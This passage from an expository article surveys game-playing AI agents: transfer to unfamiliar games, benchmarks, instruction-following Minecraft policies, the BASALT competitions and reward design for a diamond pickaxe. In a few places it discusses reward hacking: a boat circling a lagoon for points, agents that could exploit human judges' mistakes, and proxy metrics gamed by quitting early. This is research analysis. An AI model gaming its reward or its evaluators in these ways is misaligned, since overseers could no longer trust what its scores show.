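I would not rely too heavily on the exact ratios, though. If a network trained from scratch already succeeds 90% of the time, the relative gain can't exceed about 11%, so a small gain can also mean that the task was easy. The samples may also be small, since each game got only 15 attempts in the test without fine-tuning. If the fine-tuning tests were the same size and the network trained from scratch succeeded nine times out of 15, a 5% gain would be less than half an extra success.

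The comparison also leaves out the computing used for pre-training, since the two networks had equal computing only for the final stage. The collection holds about 14,000 hours of role-playing games. Magne and colleagues think this is why the role-playing game gained more than the roguelike, whose look and rules were rarer in the data.

None of this involved a reward. Pre-training reduced the hours that people would have to record in each new game, but not to zero.

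### New games with no practice at all

*Game-TARS*, from ByteDance, tested its agent zero-shot on four browser games that were not in its training data: a race, a jumping game, an endless runner called Temple Run, and a flying game. The agent beat human newcomers in the jumping and flying games and came close to them in most of the rest.

These scores are the best of at least five runs. If an agent clears a level in 30% of its runs, the chance that it clears it at least once in five is

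$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 83\%$$

The human scores were also the best from a group, here at least four people who had never played the games, so the comparison is less one-sided than it first looks. But it still compares best scores rather than typical ones. The runs were also short, with Temple Run and the jumping game lasting 20 seconds and the race ending at the first checkpoint. The team also paused the games while the agent computed its next move.

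The tests in ViZDoom, a research version of Doom, used average scores instead. The agent beat GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on almost all of the four maps. It peeked around corners and dodged projectiles, though it hadn't trained on those maps. Since its training covered more than 500 games, it was probably using skills carried over from other shooting games.

Weihao Tan, Xiangyang Li and colleagues showed transfer over much longer tasks in *Lumine*, a 2025 paper. They trained an agent on Genshin Impact, an open-world role-playing game. Without fine-tuning, it completed 100-minute missions in Wuthering Waves and the whole five-hour first chapter of Honkai: Star Rail. This takes more than quick reflexes, because the agent has to follow quests, read dialogue and use menus. But the three games are similar. They share many conventions for quest markers and menus, and the same company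 makes Genshin Impact and Honkai: Star Rail. DeepMind has also tested SIMA 2 on games it hadn't trained on, though its training included rewards.

### Zero successes in 2,400 attempts

Later in 2026, Ouyang and colleagues compared several of these agents on the same 300 Minecraft tasks while testing their own agent, Player-1. In 200 of the tasks, the agent had to kill a particular creature, and in the other 100 it had to obtain a particular item. Each agent had eight attempts per task, with a limit of 1,000 actions (50 seconds of play) per attempt.

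| Agent | Success rate | Received the task instruction? |
|---|---|---|
| NitroGen | 0% | no |
| Open-P2P | 0.29% | no |
| Qwen3.5-9B (a general model) | 9.21% | yes |
| GameScaling-27B | 23.29% | yes |

NitroGen failed every time, and Open-P2P succeeded seven times in 2,400 attempts. Qwen3.5-9B, a general vision-language model without the added gameplay training, did much better than both.

These scores don't show that copying play from 1,000 games teaches nothing useful, because neither agent was told its task (see the last column). One task was to hunt a bat on the plains at night with an iron sword and a shield. NitroGen can't take instructions, so it couldn't be told to hunt a bat. Open-P2P can take them, but Ouyang and colleagues gave it only images. Open-P2P had also been trained on Minecraft, so its low score isn't evidence about new games.

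The controls were a handicap too. NitroGen produces gamepad inputs, which someone has to translate for each game. The same mouse movement can turn the camera by different amounts in different games, and Yue and colleagues found that a poorly chosen camera setting can significantly hurt their agent's play. They also discovered that they had been shrinking images with different software in training and during play. The resulting images looked identical to the eye, but the difference changed the network's behavior. Policies this sensitive may play much worse when another team connects them to another version of a game.

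NitroGen killed none of its targets in 1,600 combat attempts, and I don't think the missing instructions fully explain this. Some Minecraft monsters attack on sight, so an agent that had learned to fight in other games might have killed a few by accident. NitroGen's fighting skills apparently didn't carry over, though the experiment can't show whether the change of game, controls or picture was responsible.

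Ouyang and colleagues' other tests gave less extreme results. Of 170 tasks in browser games, NitroGen completed 8.8%, Qwen3.5-9B 10.4% and Open-P2P 2.4%. In ViZDoom, Open-P2P did better than Qwen3.5-9B on the maps that reward killing as many enemies as possible, where its training on Doom presumably helped. It did much worse on the maps that test precise shooting. These results suggest that a policy can keep only part of a skill when its surroundings change.

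GameScaling, which accepts instructions, scored highest among the earlier agents in the Minecraft test. Kuan Zhang, Yukun Chen and colleagues built it in 2026 by further training a model on up to 1,600 hours of human play from 80 games. It completed 28% of the combat tasks but only 14% of the tasks about obtaining items.

Gameplay training seems to have weakened GameScaling's other abilities. Ouyang and colleagues tested the smaller, 9B version on text problems in mathematics, science and logic. It scored 17% to 19%, depending on the variant, while Qwen3.5-9B scored 63%. In programming it scored 20% to 22%, while Qwen3.5-9B scored 50%. If an agent needs general knowledge to make sense of an unfamiliar game, training that erases this knowledge could make it worse at new games even while it gets better at moving and aiming.

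### General models in unfamiliar games

General models approach a new game from the other side. They can read the instructions and reason about the rules, but their makers did not build them to steer a character. (They may well have seen some gameplay in training, since the companies don't publish full lists of their data.)

At the start of 2026, game-playing models were not very good at new games. Yue and colleagues cited a 2025 benchmark in which none could finish the first level of Quake, a shooter from 1996. In April, *GameWorld* (2026) introduced a test of 170 tasks in 34 browser games. The 18 combinations of models and control methods it tested often made partial progress but were far from completing tasks reliably.

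In *Game2Player*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in November with newer models and added a harder one, PlayerBench, which has 287 tasks in 50 other web games. A program measures the player's progress on each task by reading the game's internal state. In one mining game, progress rises with each delivery of iron, and the task is complete when the player buys a drill.

| Player | PlayerBench: progress | PlayerBench: tasks completed | GameWorld: progress |
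|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 69.4% | 51.8% | 82.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.7% | 39.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 60.4% | 36.2% | 69.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.9% | 38.3% | 65.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14.3% | 5.2% | 30.0% |
| GameScaling-9B | 9.6% | 3.1% | 23.6% |

PlayerBench's human figures come from 15 people playing the games for the first time, while GameWorld's comes from an expert. So the best general models now get almost as far as a human newcomer in an unfamiliar web game, although they finish fewer tasks. GPT-5.2, an older model, reached 40.6% progress in the published GameWorld results, which used a somewhat different set-up.

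GameScaling-9B scored below Qwen3.5-9B on both tests, which fits the suspicion that its gameplay training weakened some of its abilities. The gap between these small models and GPT-6.1 is harder to interpret because it reflects differences in size and general training as well as in experience with games.

The general models also had a large advantage over the humans, because Jiang and colleagues paused the game before each of the models' moves while the humans played in real time. GPT-6.1 Sol took about 22 times as long as real-time play to complete the same number of steps, and it cost about $55 per hour of play. That pace is fine for a card game but too slow for a live shooter. Open-P2P can choose 20 actions or more a second on a single consumer graphics card, but a benchmark that pauses the game doesn't measure the ability to act in real time.

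### Which skills carry over

The same work by Jiang and colleagues provides the cleanest evidence that practice in many games helps in new ones. They tested the same model before and after training, and kept the test games separate from the training games. The practice came from AI players, not humans. Jiang and colleagues used AI models to turn 518 web games into tasks with automatic progress measures, then had two kinds of AI player attempt them. One wrote a program for each game that read the positions of visible objects and pressed the keys. The other was a vision-language model that looked at screenshots and explained each move.

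Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to copy 307 hours of this play. In games that were not in this training data, its progress more than doubled to 31.2% on PlayerBench and rose 23 points to 53.1% on GameWorld.

Part of that gain came from knowing which actions had worked. During training, Jiang and colleagues gave extra weight to the actions just before a rise in progress and less to repetitive or failed ones. They also stopped a few long games from dominating the data. In a separate comparison in which the model acted without reasoning first, the results were as follows:

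| Training of Qwen3.5-9B | PlayerBench: progress | GameWorld: progress |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2% | 28.7% |
| Copying all recorded steps equally | 23.9% | 31.1% |
| Copying with the weighting | 28.6% | 33.9% |

Plain copying produced about half of the improvement, and the weighting produced the rest. The weighting needs a program that measures progress in every training game, so even without reinforcement learning, the method still uses a rule for scoring play to choose what to copy.

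Timing was one skill that carried over. In Give Up, a platformer held out of training, how far the character jumps depends largely on how long the player holds the key. After training, Jiang and colleagues' smaller model specified a hold time in 47% of its key presses, up from 1%, and its progress rose from 12.3% to 92.5%. In a bowling game, it learned to wait and follow the ball, and destroyed 39 of 40 bricks instead of two.

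Some of this may come from familiarity with the tests' controls rather than with games in general. The training data and both tests used the same format for actions, including the option to hold a key for a set time. The untrained model had the same written instructions but hardly ever used that option. Learning to use it is still a skill that works across games, though it might not help an agent with a different interface.

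Reasoning also carries over, but it helps much more when the agent can execute its decisions. Thinking before each action raised Qwen3.5-9B's progress on GameWorld by 1.3 points before the gameplay training and by 19.2 points after it.

Whether reasoning helps also depends on the game. In *Game-TARS*, the agent scored 986 in the number puzzle 2048 when it reasoned before every move and 445 when it didn't. In Doom, constant reasoning lowered its score from 13.2 to 7.2. The ByteDance team saw that the agent wrongly concluded from its own reasoning that it had already reached its goal, and then stopped acting.

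The experiments suggest that moving, fighting, timing key presses and using menus carry over fairly well between games with similar visuals and controls. Language models can read instructions and work out rules, which helps in games that look nothing like the training data. Mechanics unique to one game carry over poorly, and even a well-practised skill can fail when the camera turns faster or the picture looks slightly different.

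Skills that carry over to a new game mostly help an agent find a way to succeed. The agent still needs some way to learn what the task is. Even if NitroGen was very good at hunting bats, for example, nothing would have directed it to look for one.

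## How is an agent told what to do if it has no reward?

The Minecraft policy that Baker and colleagues cloned from online videos plays the way people in those videos tend to play. Its only input is the screen, so nobody can ask it to build a tower or find a cave. Baker and colleagues tried adding the videos' captions as a second input, but the resulting policy was only "weakly steerable" and tended to act as it would have without the text.

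Researchers can give an agent a task without a reward by fine-tuning its policy on recordings of that task, as some did with house building. But this requires new recordings and produces a separate policy for each task. Other researchers have given a single policy an extra input that describes the goal with a sentence, a video clip or a target score.

### Instructions in words

To learn what an instruction means, a policy needs recordings that come with a description of what the player was trying to do, but most recordings have none. *STEVE-1* (Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues, 2023) fills in the missing goals with a technique called hindsight relabelling. It picks random moments in a recording and treats whatever is happening at each one as the goal of the steps leading up to it. If a player wanders across a field and then digs up dirt, the walk and the digging become an example of how to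 get dirt, even if the player was looking for a cave.

Lifshitz and colleagues described the goals using MineCLIP, an existing model trained on Minecraft videos and their transcripts. MineCLIP turns a sentence or a clip of 16 images (0.8 seconds) into a list of numbers, and a sentence and a clip get similar lists if the sentence fits the clip. The team then fine-tuned Baker and colleagues' policy by behaviour cloning, with the list for the current goal, $z$, as an additional input.

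A second, much smaller network converts the numbers for a sentence into the numbers for a matching clip. It was trained on 2,000 pairs of instructions and clips matched by hand in a few hours, and on more pairs found automatically with MineCLIP.

Even then, the policy often followed its habits instead of the goal. Lifshitz and colleagues therefore ran it twice at each step, once with the goal and once without, and exaggerated the difference:

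$$\text{score} = (1+\lambda)\, f_\theta(o, z) - \lambda\, f_\theta(o)$$

Here $f_\theta$ gives each action a score, which the policy converts into a probability. Suppose the policy attacks 20% of the time without a goal and 30% when told to chop a tree, and otherwise walks on. With $\lambda = 5$, it attacks 86% of the time when told to chop a tree. The agent played best with $\lambda$ between 5 and 7, and this technique alone let it collect 15 times as much wood and 7.5 times as much dirt.

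With the right instruction, the agent collected 75 times as much dirt and 4.9 times as much wood as an agent without instructions. The fine-tuning cost only $60 in computing because the policy already had most of the skills. A network trained on the same data from scratch could dig up dirt but couldn't find and chop down trees. Lifshitz and colleagues compared several pre-trained starting points and got the best results from a version of Baker and colleagues' policy that had already been trained by RL with a hand-written reward, so the reward had partly shaped the agent's behavior before anyone gave it an instruction.

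The wording of the instruction mattered more than it would for a person. The agent collected an average of 9.2 blocks of dirt when told to "get dirt", but 26.7 when the instruction phrased the same request five different ways.

The agent had more trouble with tasks that took several steps. When Lifshitz and colleagues asked directly for a tower or for wooden planks, it almost never succeeded. When they asked for dirt first and then a tower, it succeeded half the time, and when they asked for logs first and then planks, it succeeded 70% of the time. A shaped reward would have given the agent credit for collecting logs on the way to planks. Without one, a person still had to know that logs come first, but could put that in the instructions instead.

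Researchers have since tested instruction-following agents on many more tasks. *JARVIS-VLA* (2025) covers mining, killing, crafting and smelting, and *OpenHA* (2025) uses a benchmark of nearly 1,000 tasks. Both measure how often the agent succeeds. Success rate suits tasks like these because a program can check whether a sheep is dead or the inventory contains iron.

### Instructions as video

Some goals are also hard to put into a sentence or a single picture. A picture of a finished house, for example, doesn't show how to build it. *GROOT* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) therefore used a longer clip of someone playing to instruct the agent.

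Their example is a player who stands in front of a tree with an axe. Some players chop the tree and others walk around it. To predict what happens next, a network needs to know which of these the player intends, and it can find out by watching the rest of the clip. Cai and colleagues trained one network, the encoder, to compress a whole clip into a short code $g$, and a policy to predict the player's actions from that code and the images so far. Leaving out the constants that balance the two parts, the training loss for a clip of images $s_0, \ldots, s_T$ is

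$$\sum_t -\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_1, \ldots, s_t, g) \;+\; \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(g \mid s_0, \ldots, s_T)\,\|\,p(g \mid s_0, \ldots, s_t)\big)$$

The left-hand sum is ordinary behaviour cloning with the code as an extra input. In the right-hand sum, $q$ is the encoder's estimate of the code from the whole clip, $p$ is another encoder's estimate from the images up to step $t$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart they are. This term helps keep information the policy doesn't need, such as the exact shape of the landscape in the clip, out of the code. An agent trained with this term collected twice as much seagrass and 1.5 times as much wood as one trained without it.

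Cai and colleagues tested the agent on 30 Minecraft tasks, using clips recorded in a different landscape. Ten players compared pairs of videos and chose the better performance. The agent's rating was 150 points above that of STEVE-1, the best earlier agent, which corresponds to winning about 70% of comparisons between the two. Its rating was far below that of the human players. The agent did especially well at building, where the order of steps matters. On several simpler tasks, such as shearing sheep and smelting food, it succeeded about as often as people. But it built a snow golem in only 60% of attempts, partly because it had trouble telling the items in its inventory bar apart.

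The agent also found diamonds in four of 25 attempts, while STEVE-1 found none. Cai and colleagues knew that diamonds are most common deep underground, so they showed the agent one clip of digging straight down and another of mining horizontally. The clips guided its search in the way a shaped reward otherwise would.

A clip can be ambiguous, too. If it shows someone chopping a tree beside a river, the goal could be to get wood, clear the riverbank or chop that kind of tree. Cai and colleagues found their agent quite sensitive to the choice of clip. They suspect that the encoder sometimes misses what a person would take the clip to mean, and suggest using human preferences to correct this.

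### A target score as the instruction

Another approach is to train the policy on both good and bad play, label each example with how well the player went on to do, and then give the policy the label for good play when it runs. Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) did this for 41 Atari games with a single network in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*. Their recordings came from AI players, not people, at every stage from beginner to expert.

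At each step, the network takes the recent images as input and predicts the return, which is the total reward the player will collect from then on. It then predicts the player's action given that return. The network learns to link the actions of a beginner who is about to lose with a lower return than those of an expert who is about to clear the level.

In the original single-game version of the method, a person chooses the target return, as *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (2025) explains. That is awkward across many games, because 50 points may be excellent in one game and poor in another. Lee and colleagues' network instead picks its own target, favouring returns that are high but still plausible. It draws a return $R$ with probability proportional to

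$$P_\theta(R \mid \ldots)\; \exp\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{R - R_{\text{low}}}{R_{\text{high}} - R_{\text{low}}}\right)$$

with $\kappa = 10$. Suppose returns range from −20 to 100, and the network thinks a player in this position has a 98% chance of earning 20 more points and a 2% chance of earning 80. The formula multiplies the weight of the higher return by about 148 relative to the lower one, so the network aims for 80 points about 75% of the time. It can't aim for a return that it considers impossible, because the weight would still be zero.

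Excluding the games with the highest and lowest results, the network reached 126% of the human score, while the recordings averaged 101%. It outscored a cloned policy in 31 of the 41 games. The cloned policy improved when Lee and colleagues trained it only on the best tenth of the recordings, but the network that used returns, trained on all of them, still did better.

The agent doesn't receive a reward while it plays, and nobody trains it by trial and error. But someone still has to supply a reward for every step of the recordings, because the returns are sums of those rewards. Keeping only the best tenth of the recordings also requires a score. Atari games provide one, but ordinary Minecraft videos don't come with points for each action. The reward becomes a label on the data, and any faults in it remain. For example, if circling in a lagoon scores higher than finishing a race, asking the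 agent for a high score means asking it to circle.

### Four tasks without a reward

The MineRL BASALT competitions of 2021 and 2022 tested whether agents could learn tasks for which nobody had written a reward. BASALT stands for "Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks". The original proposal, *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021), argued that earlier tests often made the goal obvious. In many Atari games, an agent that does the wrong thing dies or gets stuck, so even an agent driven only by curiosity can reach a high score. Minecraft lets players do almost anything, so an agent can't work out the task just by staying alive.

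The organisers described each of the four tasks in a short paragraph. In the 2022 version, they were:

- **Find a cave.** The agent starts on a plain and has three minutes to get inside a natural cave. It may not dig down to find one.
- **Make a waterfall.** The agent starts in the mountains with a bucket of water. It has five minutes to make a beautiful waterfall, move to a good viewpoint and "take a picture" by ending the game there.
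- **Build an animal pen.** The agent has five minutes to fence in at least two animals of the same kind next to a village house, without harming the village.
- **Build a house.** The agent has 12 minutes to build a house that matches the style of the village, again without harming it, and then look around so that viewers can see the walls and roof.

A player immediately understands the instruction "without harming the village." To turn it into a reward, a programmer would have to decide which blocks belong to the village, whether flattening a bit of ground counts as harm, and how bad it is to take a cow from somebody's pen.

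Teams received recordings of people doing the tasks and could use almost any method, including hand-written scripts. They couldn't read Minecraft's internal state beyond what the organisers provided, even to make a reward for training.

To score the agents, the organisers showed people two videos at a time and asked which agent had done the task better. A rating system called TrueSkill turned these choices into a rating for each agent. The organisers then put the four tasks on a common scale:

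$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - \mu}{\max(\sigma, 1)}$$

Here $x$ is an agent's rating on a task, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the ratings on that task. The minimum of 1 keeps tiny differences from looking large when all the agents perform about equally badly. The scores are relative, so a score of 1 in 2021 doesn't mean the same as a score of 1 in 2022.

### The 2021 competition

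The organisers supplied a cloned policy as a baseline. In the waterfall task, it learned to walk up to waterfalls but rarely made one. Shah and colleagues suspected this was because pouring the water makes up a tiny fraction of the recorded actions. A policy can predict nearly every action correctly without learning to pour.

Ten teams entered agents for all four tasks in the 2021 MineRL BASALT competition. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes how the three leading teams built theirs.

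KAIROS, the winning team, wrote much of its agent by hand. The team removed every action except movement from the recordings, then cloned a policy from them to move the agent around. Another network, trained on about 82,000 hand-labelled images, recognised things such as caves, animals and water. Hand-written rules used its output to decide what to do next. In the cave task, for instance, a script ended the game as soon as the network detected with high confidence that the agent was in a cave. KAIROS scored 2.81 on the waterfall task, far ahead of everyone else, but it was below average at finding caves and building houses.

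The runner-up, obsidian, relied only on imitation. It used inverse Q-learning, which estimates the values a player seems to place on different actions, and its policy had a memory. The memory helped the agent stay near its waterfall and end the game there. The agent had the best score for finding caves.

NotYourRL came third and did best with the animal pen. The team trained a reward model, but this didn't visibly improve the agent's behaviour, so the team entered a version that used imitation alone.

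The three teams' average scores were 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55, and Shah and colleagues thought a second round of judging might have changed their order. None of the agents made much progress on building houses. Even the best agents at finding caves succeeded far less often than people.

### The 2022 competition

The following year, teams could start from Baker and colleagues' pre-trained policy, so their agents already knew how to get around in Minecraft. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, report the scores of the leading teams and of two expert players:

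| Player | Average | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 2 | 2.43 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 |
| Human 1 | 2.17 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 |
| GoUp | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 |
| UniTeam | 0.13 | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| voggite | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 |
| Cloned baseline | −0.32 | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 |
| Random actions | −1.35 | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 |

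GoUp's average was 1.05 above the cloned baseline's but 1.44 below that of the weaker of the two humans. The baseline had been pre-trained on 70,000 hours of play and then fine-tuned on recordings of the task itself, but it still scored closer to random play than to a person.

GoUp won by scripting even more than KAIROS had. The team labelled about 26,000 images to train networks to recognise caves, animals, flat ground and mountain tops. The pre-trained policy walked the agent around until one of these networks detected a suitable place, and then hand-written code took over. For the house task, on which nobody else scored above 0.04, the team programmed the sequences of actions that put up pillars, walls and doors.

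A task can be hard to write a reward for but fairly easy to script. A reward has to give a sensible score to any house an agent might build, while GoUp only needed instructions for building one acceptable house. However, those instructions don't help an agent make a waterfall.

UniTeam made its agent search the recordings for the moment most like its current situation and copy what the player did next. It searched again when the two situations had become too different, or after 128 steps. This worked best for finding caves.

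The third-placed team, voggite, improved on plain cloning by giving more weight to rare actions. It also wrote rules for what should follow them. For example, after the agent poured out the water, it became more likely to climb down the mountain to take the picture. The cloned baseline had trouble with such changes of plan. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) attributes this to the baseline's short memory, which made it hard to tell which stage of the task it had reached.

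An agent could win more comparisons without doing the whole task well. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues also asked the judges more specific questions and published the answers in *BEDD*, their dataset from the 2022 judging. GoUp's agent made waterfalls almost as reliably as humans did, but it was much worse at choosing a good place and taking a good picture. A program that checked only for flowing water would not have detected this difference.

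### Would people steer an agent towards a glitch?

The organisers hoped that learning from people would avoid the failures of hand-written rewards. Shah and colleagues argued in their proposal that training treats a reward function as definitive in every situation, including those its designers never considered, and that it would be better to treat it as evidence of what the designers want. People can respond to behaviour they didn't foresee. Anyone watching the boat in CoastRunners circle in its lagoon would give it a low rating, even if they hadn't known the lagoon was there. The organisers therefore expected human feedback to push agents towards glitches only rarely.

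This is plausible, but the competitions hardly tested it. Shah and colleagues report that none of the top teams in 2021 used live human feedback in training. In 2022, KAIROS trained its agent partly on people's choices between videos, and another team, KABasalt, worked on a similar method. The two teams scored −0.36 and −0.38, slightly below the cloned baseline. The best agents mostly did what people had scripted or demonstrated, so they had little chance to find a glitch.

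An agent trained hard to please human judges might also learn to exploit their mistakes. The judges see only a video, and Shah and colleagues acknowledged that judges might overlook something important or care too much about something trivial. In 2022, Milani and colleagues threw out about one answer in eight as low quality. In the remaining comparisons, judges called a draw between 28% and 44% of the time, depending on the task. In 2021, KAIROS won the prize for the most human-like agent with one that ran largely on hand-written rules. That was a reasonable choice because the prize was for how the agent looked, but it shows that an agent can look human on video even if it works very differently from a human.

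The organisers wanted research on learning from human feedback, but the leaderboard depended only on who the judges thought had done the task better, and writing scripts turned out to be a good way to win. Milani and colleagues note that competitions of this kind usually offer some way to place high without following their intent. The organisers had allowed scripts on purpose, and in 2022 they offered separate prizes for interesting research. Still, the ranking left out part of what they wanted, as the score in CoastRunners did, even though people did the judging.

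Human feedback should help against a glitch that people can see and have time to look for. We can't tell from the BASALT results how well such feedback keeps working when an agent trains against it for millions of attempts.

### The same tasks in 2026

In October 2026, Ryu and colleagues returned to the BASALT tasks with Mirror, the agent that learns which keys to press by trying to follow generated videos. For each task, they fine-tuned the video model on recordings of people doing it that did not include their key presses. The agent then practised for five hours of game time, with no reward and no scripts.

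Mirror did better than every earlier method that didn't depend on hand-written knowledge of the tasks. The comparison included STEVE-1, GROOT, the agents from *JARVIS-VLA* and *OpenHA*, and a cloned policy fine-tuned from Baker and colleagues' network. On tasks with several steps, the agents that had learned from recorded key presses tended to drift into situations unlike those in the recordings. Mirror makes each new plan from what is on the screen, so after a mistake the video model can show how to recover. This allows correction without a reward, but only if the video model has learned what a recovery looks like.

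The video model also didn't follow its task closely enough on its own, so Ryu and colleagues compared the predictions it made with and without the task and amplified the difference. Lifshitz and colleagues had used a similar method on actions three years earlier.

As far as Ryu and colleagues know, Mirror is the first agent to complete the waterfall task using only learned behaviour. This is less clear-cut because obsidian's agent in the 2021 competition had also learned to place waterfalls by imitation. However, obsidian had simplified the controls, while Mirror used the full keyboard and mouse.

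Ryu and colleagues used objective criteria for success in the cave and waterfall tasks. This makes agents easier to compare but brings back the problem that Milani and colleagues found with GoUp, whose waterfalls were much better than its pictures of them. Mirror's success rate shows that an agent can learn to make a waterfall from videos alone, but it is weaker evidence of whether the waterfall is beautiful.

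### Someone still has to judge the result

An instruction works best when it describes something the agent can already do. Demonstrations can also show things nobody thought to write down, such as what a village house usually looks like. But neither gives the agent a way to check whether it has succeeded.

Shah and colleagues report that, without a reward, the teams in 2021 found it hard to tell whether a change had made an agent better. A public leaderboard let people compare videos during the competition, but it had too few votes to be reliable, and its ranking was completely different from the final one.

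Simple measurements can help, but they are poor substitutes for a reward. *BEDD* suggests counting right-clicks to estimate how many blocks an agent has placed, and movement key presses to estimate how far it has walked. It warns against training an agent to raise these counts, since the agent could easily exploit them. The 95% success rate it reports for the human recordings is only the share of games that the player ended deliberately, rather than by dying or running out of time. That is a reasonable measure for experienced players who were trying to do the task, but an agent rewarded for it would learn to end the game immediately by pressing Escape.

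People can make the judgement themselves, but they are slow. The 3,049 comparisons from 2022 took 273 hours, or more than five minutes each. That is manageable for ranking a few finished agents, but at the same pace, a million comparisons for training would take about 90,000 hours.

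## What does a hand-written reward add after pre-training?

A program can check instantly whether a Minecraft player has made a diamond pickaxe, so a reward for that goal can score a million games without human judges. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (2025), a paper on preparing cloned policies for later reinforcement learning, gives a reason to want such a reward even after an agent has learned by copying. It notes that learning only from recordings without rewards generally limits how well a policy can do.

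Two Minecraft experiments show how much a reward adds. In 2022, Baker and colleagues continued training their cloned policy with RL and a hand-written reward. In 2025, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap trained an agent called Dreamer 4 with a reward but without letting it play the real game during training (*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*).

### A price list for a diamond pickaxe

Baker and colleagues gave their agent 10 minutes in a new world to make a diamond pickaxe, a task that usually takes a proficient player more than 20. The player has to collect wood, make a wooden pickaxe, and use it to mine stone for a stone pickaxe. The stone pickaxe can mine iron ore, which the player smelts into ingots in a furnace to make an iron pickaxe. The player needs the iron pickaxe to mine the three diamonds, which are deep underground and often near lava.

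The reward paid for every item on this route:

| Item | Points each | Number that earn points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 1/8 | 8 | 1 |
| Planks | 1/20 | 20 | 1 |
| Stick | 1/16 | 16 | 1 |
| Crafting table | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cobblestone | 1/11 | 11 | 1 |
| Stone pickaxe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Furnace | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coal | 2/5 | 5 | 2 |
| Torch | 1/8 | 16 | 2 |
| Iron ore | 4/3 | 3 | 4 |
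| Iron ingot | 4/3 | 3 | 4 |
| Iron pickaxe | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Diamond | 8/3 | no limit | 8 for three |
| Diamond pickaxe | 8 | no limit | 8 for one |

Each type of wooden or stone item is worth one point in total, with two points for items that need coal, four for iron items and eight for diamond items. Baker and colleagues divided each total by the quantity a player needs, so a single plank earns only a fraction of a point. If every plank had earned a full point, the agent might have made 20 planks and neglected the crafting table. Everything before the diamonds adds up to 24 points, and three diamonds and a diamond pickaxe bring the total to 40.

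The list of rewarded items reflects what people expected to be useful. Baker and colleagues included coal for fuel, torches to light the tunnels and keep monsters away, and three more logs than the recipes require. But the trained agent rarely collected the extra logs, placed torches or burned coal.

The intermediate payments matter because RL discounts later rewards. In this experiment, each step of delay multiplied a reward by 0.999. At the start of a 12,000-step game, a diamond pickaxe made at the very end was therefore worth

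$$8 \times 0.999^{12{,}000} \approx 0.00005 \text{ points}$$

A log a few seconds away is worth far more to the agent than a distant diamond, but some gaps between rewards remained long. After the agent gets an iron pickaxe, discounting reduces the reward for a diamond 10,000 steps away to about 1/22,000 of its full value. To cross such a gap, the agent has to rely mostly on habits it copied from people.

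### The same rewards from different starting points

Baker and colleagues trained agents on this list under four conditions. To save computing power, they used a pre-trained network with about 248 million parameters, half the size of their largest. A full run covered about 1.4 million games and took about six days on 80 GPUs, with nearly 57,000 CPUs mostly running the game.

One agent started with random behaviour, and another started from the broad policy cloned from web videos. The other two started from the early-game model, which is that same policy fine-tuned on the first five minutes of videos about new worlds. One of these two trained without the KL penalty, which discourages the agent from drifting from its starting behaviour.

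| Starting policy | KL penalty | Average reward | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | no | almost none | occasional sticks |
| Broad cloned policy | yes | about 13 | iron ore and furnaces |
| Early-game model | yes | about 25 | diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of games |
| Early-game model | no | stalled early | logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

The random agent had the same reward as the best one, so a carefully written reward was not enough by itself. Copying human play was not enough either. Hafner and colleagues later tested the early-game policy without any RL in 1,000 one-hour games. It made a crafting table in 4.7% of them and never made a wooden pickaxe. After RL, Baker and colleagues' agent made an iron pickaxe in more than 80% of 10-minute games. The two tests may have used networks of different sizes, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

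The agent also compares well with the contractors whom Baker and colleagues asked to make a diamond pickaxe:

| Item | Agent, 10-minute games | People, 20-minute games |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | over 80% | 57% |
| Diamond | almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

The agent found diamonds slightly more often than people did, in half the time. But when it found diamonds, it went on to make a diamond pickaxe only about one time in eight, compared with about four times in five for people. The time limit probably explains part of this difference, because an agent that finds its first diamond in the ninth minute has little time to find two more and get to a crafting table.

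### Keeping skills until they earn something

The agent without the KL penalty failed because of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills while learning new ones. The same network controls how the agent chops trees and how it uses a furnace, so training that makes it chop trees more reliably may also make it worse with furnaces. The reward can't correct this until the agent gets far enough to use a furnace, and it may have lost the skill by the time it has iron ore to smelt.

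To prevent this, Baker and colleagues kept a frozen copy of the starting policy, $\pi_{\text{pt}}$, and penalised the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, for moving away from it:

$$L_{\text{KL}} = \rho \sum_a \pi_{\text{pt}}(a \mid o)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{pt}}(a \mid o)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid o)}$$

Here $o$ stands for the images so far, the sum runs over the possible actions $a$, and $\rho$ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum is zero if the two policies agree.

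Suppose the frozen policy opens a furnace 1% of the time in some situation and otherwise walks on. If the new policy opens it only once in 10,000 times, the sum is 0.036. If the new policy opens it once in a million times, the sum is 0.082, and the sum grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The agent can use the furnace less often, but the penalty discourages it from stopping altogether.

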